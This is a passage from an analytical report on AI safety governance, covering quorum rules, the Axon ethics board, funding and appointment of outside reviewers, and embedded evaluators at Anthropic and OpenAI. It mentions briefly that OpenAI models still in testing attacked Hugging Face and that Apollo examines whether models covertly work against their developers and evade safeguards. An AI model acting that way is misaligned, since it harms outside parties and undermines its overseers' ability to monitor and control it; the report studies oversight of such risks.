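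| Outside votes needed | Safe releases approved | Unsafe releases approved, independent votes | Unsafe releases approved, shared briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 48.8% | 36.2% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 9.2% |

If 20 of 100 releases are unsafe and votes are independent, requiring two outside votes instead of one stops about eight more unsafe releases and delays two more safe ones, which is a good tradeoff. Requiring three instead of two stops only two more unsafe releases and delays 19 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does at least ten times as much harm as delaying a safe one.

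However, the outsiders probably won't vote independently, because they read the same Capabilities Report and hear the same staff present it. The last column of the table illustrates this by assuming that the report omits the flaw in one of every eight unsafe cases, and that each outsider then has a 90% chance of approving the release, the same as for a safe one. In the other seven cases, each has only a 10% chance of approving it. Each outsider still approves 20% of unsafe releases overall, so nobody could detect the problem from one outsider's record. But 9.2% of unsafe releases now get approval from all three, more than 11 times as many as if they voted independently.

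Adding a fourth or fifth outside member who reads the same report would do little to uncover a fact missing from it. Giving the three outside members different sources of information would help more. One could interview the testers without their managers, and another could have an outside firm repeat a test. All three could also write down a provisional vote before the discussion, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway the others.

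### The Axon ethics board

No voting rule helps if the company acts without asking for a vote. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board's role was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon promised in writing to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them.

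The arrangement worked fairly well for several years. Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The members attributed both decisions to their own influence in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022).

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's review, which took more than a year. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which police facing an armed person would send in a drone instead of firing a gun. Tasers then reached at most 25 feet, so officers often couldn't use one safely against someone with a weapon. The board first designed the safest pilot project it could. Among other safeguards, the drone couldn't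 fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the shot complied with the rules. The members then voted on whether the pilot should go ahead.

In May 2022 they advised against it by eight votes to four. American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year, and the four members in favour thought the drone could prevent many of those deaths. The eight took that benefit seriously but doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many officers who lose their jobs for misconduct find work at another agency.

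Before the board could explain its reasoning to Axon, a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it had "formally begun development" of a Taser drone to stop mass shootings, and proposed a public discussion about putting such drones in schools. The board had never evaluated that use and had warned Axon for years against the kind of constant surveillance the plan involved. The board had two days' notice of the announcement, according to flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*, a blog post relaying a report by the news site Protocol. The board's chair, law professor Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" chief executive Rick Smith to consult the board before going public, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

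Nine of the board's 12 members announced their resignations on 6 June. (The often-repeated total of 11 was the board's size in 2019.) Only eight members had opposed the pilot, so at least one who had supported it resigned too. This fits the members' explanation that they had always accepted a purely advisory role, but would not accept the company breaking its promise to consult them.

Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Smith conceded that Axon had moved quickly but called the drone "an idea, not a product", according to Police Magazine. So the resignations achieved more than the vote had, at least for a while. But in April 2023 Axon again described armed robots as an opportunity to explore, and in July it bought a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. An Axon executive led the new advisory council, which the company had set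 up in September 2022. The council still exists, and Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026) calls it independent.

The original board needed the power to make Axon wait. A stricter quorum would not have helped, because all of the board's members came from outside the company.

### Ways round a quorum

A consent rule would give a committee that power, but would also give managers in a hurry more reason to look for a way around it.

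A developer might bypass outside members by not referring a matter to the review body at all. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Sam Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no". She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether she was right about Altman. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it ran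 jointly with OpenAI.

The remedy is to take the choice away from managers. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI defined levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release. Engineers could enforce such a trigger by setting the deployment software to reject any model without a recorded sign-off. Outside members should also be able to call a model in for review themselves, which they can do only if they hear about it. Axon's board had a useful practice of naming one of its members each year to hear concerns directly from the company's AI staff.

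Outsiders can also attend and vote without having had time to read the evidence. In 2024 OpenAI's schedule for testing GPT-4o was so tight that executives agreed on a "fallback plan", according to an OpenAI representative cited in the Sun Journal. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that staff had already tested. This sensible precaution let the company keep its launch date without relying on a good result. A charter could also bar any vote until five working days after the complete file arrives, and let any outsider postpone the vote if the file is late.

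Bypassing outside members is harder to catch when a developer splits a release into small changes. Suppose an update needs full review if it raises a model's success rate on hacking tasks by at least ten percentage points. A developer could make four updates that each add three points, and none would need full review. If reviewers instead compare each update with the last version the full committee approved, the fourth update triggers a review because it brings the total gain to 12 points.

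Managers could also misuse an emergency procedure. The charter could limit emergency approval to changes that restrict or repair a model, require a call to at least one outside member, and make the approval lapse after 72 hours unless the committee confirms it under the normal consent rule. Requiring the developer to publish how often it used the procedure would make it harder to use routinely.

Companies can also deploy a system before review by calling it a trial. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, years after the ethics board had opposed it. Smith called this "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to the Daily Herald. The provincial privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the afternoon they unveiled the trial. Her office warned that its review might not finish until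 the trial was over, according to Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. She disagreed with the police's claim that they didn't need her feedback at the "proof of concept" stage.

For an AI developer, the equivalent is letting staff or automated agents use a new model inside the company before the committee has seen it. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI models that were still in testing. The remedy is to tie sign-offs to what a model can reach, requiring one before it gets access to the internet or the company's code and another before customers use it.

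Recusals can leave a committee with too few outside votes even when everyone behaves properly. Suppose a release needs votes from two of the three outside members, but one must step aside because the developer funds her laboratory, and another because he advises a big customer. Only one outside vote remains, so the release stalls, or managers argue that the rule no longer applies. The charter should name substitutes in advance and keep the two-vote requirement. The remaining outside members, not the chief executive, should settle disputes about who has to step aside.

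If the same rule removed all six insiders because they own shares, the three outsiders would be two short of a quorum. A developer could reasonably let the insiders vote anyway, because the consent rule is meant to offset their conflict of interest.

### Written dissent and published votes

A single outsider can still lose a vote under a two-of-three rule. She should be able to attach a written dissent to the sign-off, so that the directors above the committee read her reasons before the release. If a test she questioned turns out to be faulty, the dissent will show that the problem was foreseeable.

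The former Axon members' report is a good model of such a record. It gives the vote and the arguments on both sides without attributing them to individuals. Axon had agreed to a public report on the board's decision, though the members' confidentiality agreements still kept them from revealing nonpublic product information. Another company might refuse to allow any report once it knew the result of the vote. A developer's agreements with its outside members should therefore let them disclose the vote and the gist of a dissent, without details that would help an attacker.

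Developers should publish separate vote counts for insiders and outsiders. If the charter requires only one outside vote, a release can pass seven to two with both dissenting votes coming from outsiders, which should worry the public more than dissent from two insiders.

If votes are published, members may start voting to impress an audience, and employees who oppose a release may face pressure from colleagues. Leaving out names helps, but with only three outsiders, a vote of three to nil still reveals how each of them voted. A committee might also bargain in private until it can report a unanimous result, which is a reason to keep the provisional votes as well. A regulator or library should hold copies of whatever the developer publishes, in case the developer removes it. The Markup found that Axon's website no longer carried the old board's reports and recommendations.

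### Delay and deadlock

Schuett and colleagues warn that strict quorums can bias a board towards inaction. If each outsider has a 90% chance of being free for a meeting, all three can attend only 72.9% of the time. Absences also make a consent rule stricter. Under the two-of-three rule, they cut the share of safe releases that pass at the first meeting from 97.2% to 90.5%. Substitutes, video calls and a second meeting within a few days would recover most of that loss.

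Some delays do harm. The four Axon members who supported the pilot believed that people would die if it were refused, and a developer might make the same argument about delaying a model that finds flaws in hospital software. It would be better to let the developer appeal to the board of directors, which would have to publish its reasons if it overruled the outside members, than to set a deadline after which silence counts as approval, because managers could then get approval by waiting.

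The quorum of five also makes it harder to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous after it goes on sale, because the three outsiders can't hold a valid meeting unless at least two insiders attend. The charter should therefore make pausing a model easier than approving one. For example, it could let any two outsiders order a ten-day pause while the full committee arranges to meet.

Smith had a different objection to giving Axon's board binding power. According to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*, he argued that the company would then have to make sure the board had "a stronger balance of pro-public safety views", and that this would defeat the purpose of having an advisory board. AI developers may reason the same way and appoint more agreeable outsiders once those outsiders can block a release. A consent rule offers little protection against this if the company chooses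 the members.

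## Who should appoint, pay and be able to remove outside members?

A developer that chooses its outside members, pays them and can dismiss them has several ways to keep them agreeable. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, because researchers there changed the auditors' terms of work at randomly selected factories and measured the effects.

### The Gujarat experiment

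Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, much as a developer would choose and pay the outside members of its safety review body.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories with the regulator's help. They left about half of the factories under the old rules and randomly assigned each of the others an auditor it had to accept. A central pool paid these auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second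 year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings also earned more than the least accurate ones.

Under the old rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Honest measurement would usually have cost more, so some auditors presumably skipped some readings. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limits.

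The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. It didn't end them, since auditors still reported suspiciously many dust readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors. If outside members serve on bad terms, a developer may do better to improve those terms than to search hard for people of good character.

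Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, and the share of readings within legal limits barely rose. A few very high readings under the old system enlarge the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

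### Why the experiment can't isolate payment

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The changes also probably depend on one another. A flat fee from a central pool does little if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Even if auditors are randomly assigned, a factory can still bribe its auditor when nobody repeats the readings. A developer that moved its outside members' pay into a trust and changed nothing else therefore couldn't expect anything like the 80% improvement.

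The evidence on the bonuses for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that auditors became more honest. But all of those auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

The old rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Term limits evidently don't help much when the next client wants the same leniency.

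Back-checks would be harder to apply to a safety review body. An outside firm could repeat a random sample of a developer's tests, and the developer could pay testers partly for accuracy. But a bonus for accurate judgements of acceptable risk would mostly reward members for agreeing with whoever decided which judgements were accurate.

### Review boards that sponsors pay

Commercial institutional review boards also judge the people who pay them. A drug or device company can choose which board reviews its trial, so a board that often refuses studies may lose business to others.

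In *Human Subjects Research* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described testing the system of trial review boards with invented companies, counterfeit documents and an imaginary medical device. Its investigators sent a plan for a fake trial to three real boards. Two objected, and one response called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", according to ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials*. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, found the trial "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously. The investigators also invented a review board, and the Department of Health and Human Services approved an application that relied on that board.

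All three real boards were commercial, so the test doesn't show that boards paid by sponsors can't refuse them. But a dishonest sponsor needs only one lenient board. Three boards are far too few to estimate the real approval rate, but if a third of boards would approve a bad study, a sponsor who tried three at random would get at least one approval about 70% of the time. A developer with a single review body can't try another after a refusal, but it can choose lenient members when it appoints them.

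Coast later said it had trusted "the professional credentials of the distinguished men and women" on its board. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Exposure can therefore ruin a lenient reviewer, but exposing Coast took an undercover investigation. Honest sponsors had no reason to find out how Coast would treat a dangerous trial, and a dishonest sponsor whose dangerous trial was approved had no reason to complain.

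GAO's later report *Institutional Review Boards* traced the mergers of independent boards that formed one large company, Advarra, and called for better federal oversight and an examination of how effective boards are. Consolidation could make boards somewhat more independent, since a large board loses little by refusing a single client and sponsors have fewer alternatives. But even a large board has reason to please a sponsor with hundreds of trials. A developer's own review body has only one client, so it lacks even the limited protection that a large board gets from having many.

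### Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers

Google's management chose the eight members of the AI council that it shut down after a week in 2019. They included the head of a drone company and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the Heritage president because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, a privacy researcher, announced that he wouldn't serve, and the council never met.

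A different selection process might not have prevented the protests, because any politically mixed panel will include people whom some employees dislike. But management alone had picked the members, so nobody else had a reason to defend the choices. Google could also end the council as easily as it had created it. If an outside committee had published a shortlist and invited objections, the dispute would probably have come before the appointments, when candidates would have been easier to replace.

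The panel that reviewed DeepMind Health's work with British hospitals had better terms. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, set up the panel in 2016. Its members were unpaid, but they could publish what they found and had a budget for investigations, part of which they spent on a security audit of DeepMind's systems. They published two annual reports, which included some criticism.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams, its app for hospital staff, would move to Google. The review panel had been set up for a British company, and DeepMind thought it unlikely to suit a global one. The company could therefore end the review by moving the work to another part of the group, without dismissing any reviewer or objecting to any report.

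Frontier developers can reorganise, as OpenAI did in 2025. A charter for outside members should therefore bind any part of the corporate group that takes over the models, and any later buyer. Otherwise, members could lose their protection from dismissal in a reorganisation or sale.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has tried harder than most technology companies to pay its critics without controlling them. According to its Oversight Board, Meta promised the board $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later. The money goes into a Delaware trust, and Meta can't take it back. A trust company holds the money and pays it out as three to six individual trustees direct. These trustees also manage the company that runs the board. Meta therefore can't punish members for an unwelcome ruling by stopping their pay the following month.

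The Oversight Board's trust agreement, as amended in December 2025, gives Meta more influence over who the trustees are than over the trust's money (Oversight Board, 2025). Meta appoints the individual trustees and names their chair, who decides tied votes. It can't appoint a serving board member as a trustee. Trustees serve a first term of two years and can then serve any number of three-year terms. They earn $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, before adjustment for inflation.

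Meta can direct a trustee to resign without giving a reason during the last six months of any term and the first months of a renewed term. The published text is garbled where it gives the length of the second period, which seems to be either six or 12 months. On either reading, a trustee has at least 18 months in the middle of a three-year term when Meta can't use this power. But a trustee who wants another term has to consider Meta's opinion as the current term nears its end.

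Meta can also remove a trustee at any time if somebody has filed a formal complaint with the police or a similar authority accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct, even if nobody has established that the accusation is true. Meta may never have used this clause unfairly, but removal "for cause" should require a finding of misconduct, not just an accusation.

The board members have more distance from Meta. The board's charter gives them up to three three-year terms and doesn't let the trustees remove a member over a content decision. Under the trust agreement, the managers of the board's company need the trustees' consent to end a member's contract early, but the trustees are also those managers, so the same people make the decision and consent to it. Changing the charter is harder because it takes a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board's members and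 Meta's consent.

### What happens when the trust runs low

The trust agreement doesn't require Meta to add money, apart from some insurance premiums if the trust can't cover them. The trustees can recommend more funding, but Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion".

In early April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. The sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) linked the news to a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its content moderation system.

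In May the board announced that Meta would pay enough to keep it operating through 2028. Carozza, the board's co-chair, welcomed the decision in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* and wrote that the money would go into the irrevocable trust. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta did not disclose the amount. The announcement doesn't contradict Platformer's report, which was about what might happen after 2028.

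The trust protected the board for years, but not permanently. As the money runs down, members and staff know that Meta will decide whether to replace the money. They may become more careful about offending the company, or less careful because they feel they have little to lose. Nobody has measured which has happened.

The board could depend less on Meta by working for other companies. According to Platformer, one option under discussion was for the trust to create a new entity to review decisions for other platforms. The trust's purpose is broad enough to allow this, but under the agreement the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company. Carozza also wrote that the board would share its lessons with AI developers.

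Meta controls what it refers to the board as well as the board's funding. Platformer's sources said the company had been referring fewer cases and policy questions, and paying members in full does little good if they have nothing to review.

### Who could cut the money at an AI developer?

Suppose a frontier developer's three outside members each earn $200,000 a year, share six staff who cost $400,000 a year each, and have $2 million a year for outside tests, for a total of $5 million a year. These figures are invented, but any plausible total would be small for a company whose major releases may be worth billions. The source of the money therefore matters mainly because it determines who can stop the funding.

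| Source | Who can cut the money? | When? | At what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company salary | Executives or the board of directors | At any time the contract allows, or at renewal | Little beyond bad publicity |
| Multi-year trust | The company, by refusing to refill it | When the existing money runs out | Bad publicity long before it saves any money |
| Industry levy set by law | Legislators or the authority that sets the levy | At the next budget or change in the law | A public political decision |
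| Philanthropy | The donor | Usually when a grant ends | Very little |
| Public money | Legislators or ministers | Usually every year | Political criticism, if anyone notices |

A company salary is the simplest and weakest option. A contract with a fixed fee and a fixed term would stop the chief executive from cutting a member's pay after a refusal, but she could still let the contract expire.

A trust is better, and a developer could improve on Meta's version by paying several years ahead on a rolling basis. It would put in $25 million at the start of 2027, enough for five years. In 2028 it would pay for 2032, in 2029 for 2033, and so on. If executives were angry about a refusal in 2028 and stopped paying, they would face criticism immediately, but the members would still have money until the end of 2031. The duty to keep paying should also be in a contract that someone outside the company,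 such as a state attorney general, can enforce.

If outside members were paid from a compulsory levy on developers, like the one that funds the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, no single developer could stop the payments. Developers could still lobby for a smaller levy, but they would have to persuade legislators or a public authority, and opponents could object.

Philanthropists could fund a trial quickly. The central pool in Gujarat worked this way, but the researchers raised the money for a two-year experiment, not as a permanent source. Donors can also have their own interests. One who owns shares in a rival might gain from delays, and one who opposes advanced AI altogether might fund only members who would refuse everything. A developer could then fairly complain of bias.

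Paying outside members with public money makes them less dependent on the developer but may make them dependent on the government. Ministry officials who want a model for military use could press members to approve it quickly, and officials who are angry with the developer could press them to refuse. Legislators can also lose interest in funding the members. A multi-year appropriation, paid into a separate fund, would make members less dependent on each year's budget.

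Until a law creates a levy, the rolling trust looks like the best of these options, because a developer can set it up now and can't quickly undo it.

### Choosing the members

Even a well-funded trust does little good if the chief executive picks members who never refuse anything. OpenAI leaves appointments to its nonprofit parent, and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Both arrangements keep the choice away from the company's managers. However, a group that chooses its own successors can become insular, and outsiders cannot easily correct a bad choice.

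A modified form of Gujarat's random assignment is worth adopting. Suppose an outside authority keeps a register of 30 qualified people, ten of whom are lenient. A developer that can choose freely and knows who is lenient can fill all three outside seats with lenient members. If the seats are filled by random draw, the chance that all three members are lenient is only 3%, and the chance that at least two are is 25%. If approval requires two of the three outside votes, two lenient members are enough, so a random draw reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

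An outside member needs months to learn how a developer tests its models, whereas the Gujarat auditors took the same kinds of reading at every factory. Drawing new members for every release would waste that knowledge. A developer could instead draw members for long terms, or keep two standing members and draw the third for each major release. It would also have to remove people with conflicts of interest from the register before the draw. Experts are scarce, so this might leave very few names.

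If there is no such register, a committee that excludes executives could nominate two or three candidates for each seat, and an outside authority could choose among them. The developer would keep some influence over members' competence and confidentiality but couldn't be sure of getting its preferred candidate. In a weaker version, the authority could only veto candidates, as Britain's nuclear regulator can.

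### Terms and removal

A member who can be reappointed has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. A single term of about six years would remove that reason, but the developer would lose an experienced member every time a term ended, and a member's technical knowledge could go out of date before then. Training and expert staff could help keep that knowledge current, while a short renewable term would again give members a reason to please whoever reappoints them.

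Outside members' terms should end at different times. If one of three seats came up for appointment every two years, an appointer who wanted a more lenient panel would normally need at least two years to replace two members. Death, illness or resignation could speed this up, so the same appointment rules should apply to mid-term replacements.

Outside members should be removable only for a specific, proven reason, such as leaking dangerous information, hiding a conflict of interest or repeatedly missing meetings. An arbitrator or court should decide whether the accusation is true. If it is serious, a substitute could serve until the decision, which would protect the company's secrets without giving the company control of the member's vote. The charter should also say that a vote against a release is never cause for removal, and that closing the body counts as removing everyone on it. DeepMind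 Health's reviewers had no such protection against closure.

### Shares, fees and later jobs

Outside members should sell any shares in the developer before their first review, and the developer should never pay them in shares or options. They should also sell shares in competitors, because a member who owns a rival's stock can profit if the developer is delayed. Broad index funds are a reasonable exception. A private company may control when former employees can sell their shares, so an expert with a large holding might have to decline the seat or wait until they can sell.

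A developer could adopt the ban on consulting fees that applies to audit committees, and extend it to grants and free computing time for a member's laboratory. Some good academics would then refuse to serve, because the computing time is worth more to their research than the seat. The developer could try to keep them by letting an independent fund decide who receives its research grants.

The hope of a later job at the developer may be an outside member's largest temptation. A member who earns $200,000 a year and hopes for a $1 million job there has more to gain from the job than from the seat. A two-year waiting period after the member leaves would make that reward less certain. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from taking a job, so a developer there should itself publicly commit not to hire former members as employees or consultants during that time. This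 rule wouldn't stop a member from hoping for a job at another developer, which might prefer someone with a record of frequent approvals.

### Legal costs and staff

An outside member may fear a lawsuit from shareholders if she blocks a release, or from victims if she approves one that goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise to pay such legal costs and damages. If the developer can withhold it after a dispute, the developer has another way to pressure her. Meta's trust agreement is a useful model. The trust indemnifies trustees, can pay their legal costs in advance and continues to cover them after they leave, except where a court finds bad faith or reckless indifference. That exception matters because a member with complete immunity would have less reason to review the evidence carefully.

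However, the indemnity comes out of the same trust that pays for the board's work, so one expensive lawsuit could use up money meant for reviews. A developer should buy separate insurance, pay the premiums several years ahead where insurers allow it, and let the members choose their own lawyers.

The members also need to hire their own staff. At American medical boards, staff seemed to matter more than outside seats. Like an audit committee, the members should be able to pay outside advisers without asking an executive. Their staff should work for the trust, with pay and promotion that don't depend on the developer. Otherwise a developer could leave a difficult member in her seat but reassign the engineers who help her understand the tests. Staff are also easy to cut when money is short. Platformer's sources said employees at Meta's Oversight Board were preparing for another round of layoffs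 while the company was still negotiating over the board's future.

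## Could external evaluators take the place of outside members?

Unlike outside members of a safety review body, external evaluators have no vote on a model's release. But they can spend months examining the model, while outside members may see only the evidence that managers prepare. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies, where they can see much more than before. A developer with such evaluators could argue that it doesn't need outside members.

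### Promises of employee-like access

Until recently, evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on a company's procedures, which evaluators cannot learn about by questioning the finished model. They could not find out this way, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of a model that staff use.

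In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into the laboratories, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to thezvi. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

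### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had employee-like access. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

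METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. The company can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

UA.News describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. A customer who hears that independent evaluators have examined a model should therefore ask which tier they were in.

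Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, over the past year. A reviewer of a finished report can find weak arguments in it, but someone working inside the company is more likely to discover what the report left out.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. According to an NPR story carried by MPR News, the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. But METR had no power to make Anthropic slow down.

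Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. His objection applies even more strongly to a committee of part-time directors, who have less time to read the same documents.

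### The letter from three dismissed employees

Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The following week the three researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council.

Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

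OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for inappropriately sharing information during outside work on safety, according to thezvi. They deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs didn't allow. Their letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and a company needs to stop staff from giving away secrets. But their broader concern doesn't depend on who was right. Employees who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will probably avoid outsiders altogether, including those the company has let in.

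Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and not to use the dismissals as a reason to limit auditors' access. The rules OpenAI agreed with its assessors the next month are clearer but also restrictive.

### OpenAI's programme

On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro, the company said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

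| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, with "deep access" that nobody has defined | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
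| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Samples of checkpoints, records of the run and of tests, and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and safety documents | A report after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |

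Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

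If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't report even what an approved employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An employee who wanted to warn Apollo about her manager would still need to let the company know first, so she might prefer the anonymous reporting channel that California law requires.

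Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

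Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Thezvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests it values its independence. But if a client has tried to buy an assessor, the assessor should have to explain what would happen if the client made another offer.

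### Complaints and OpenAI's reply

Critics complained mostly that this was not what Altman had promised. Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the agreement covers a single training run. A second METR study, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Thezvi also noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers such checks an evaluator's main job.

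*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a lack of time can limit an evaluator. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

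OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. If OpenAI extends these pilots, they may turn out to be a sensible way to test security before giving outsiders more access.

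### An audit team inside the company

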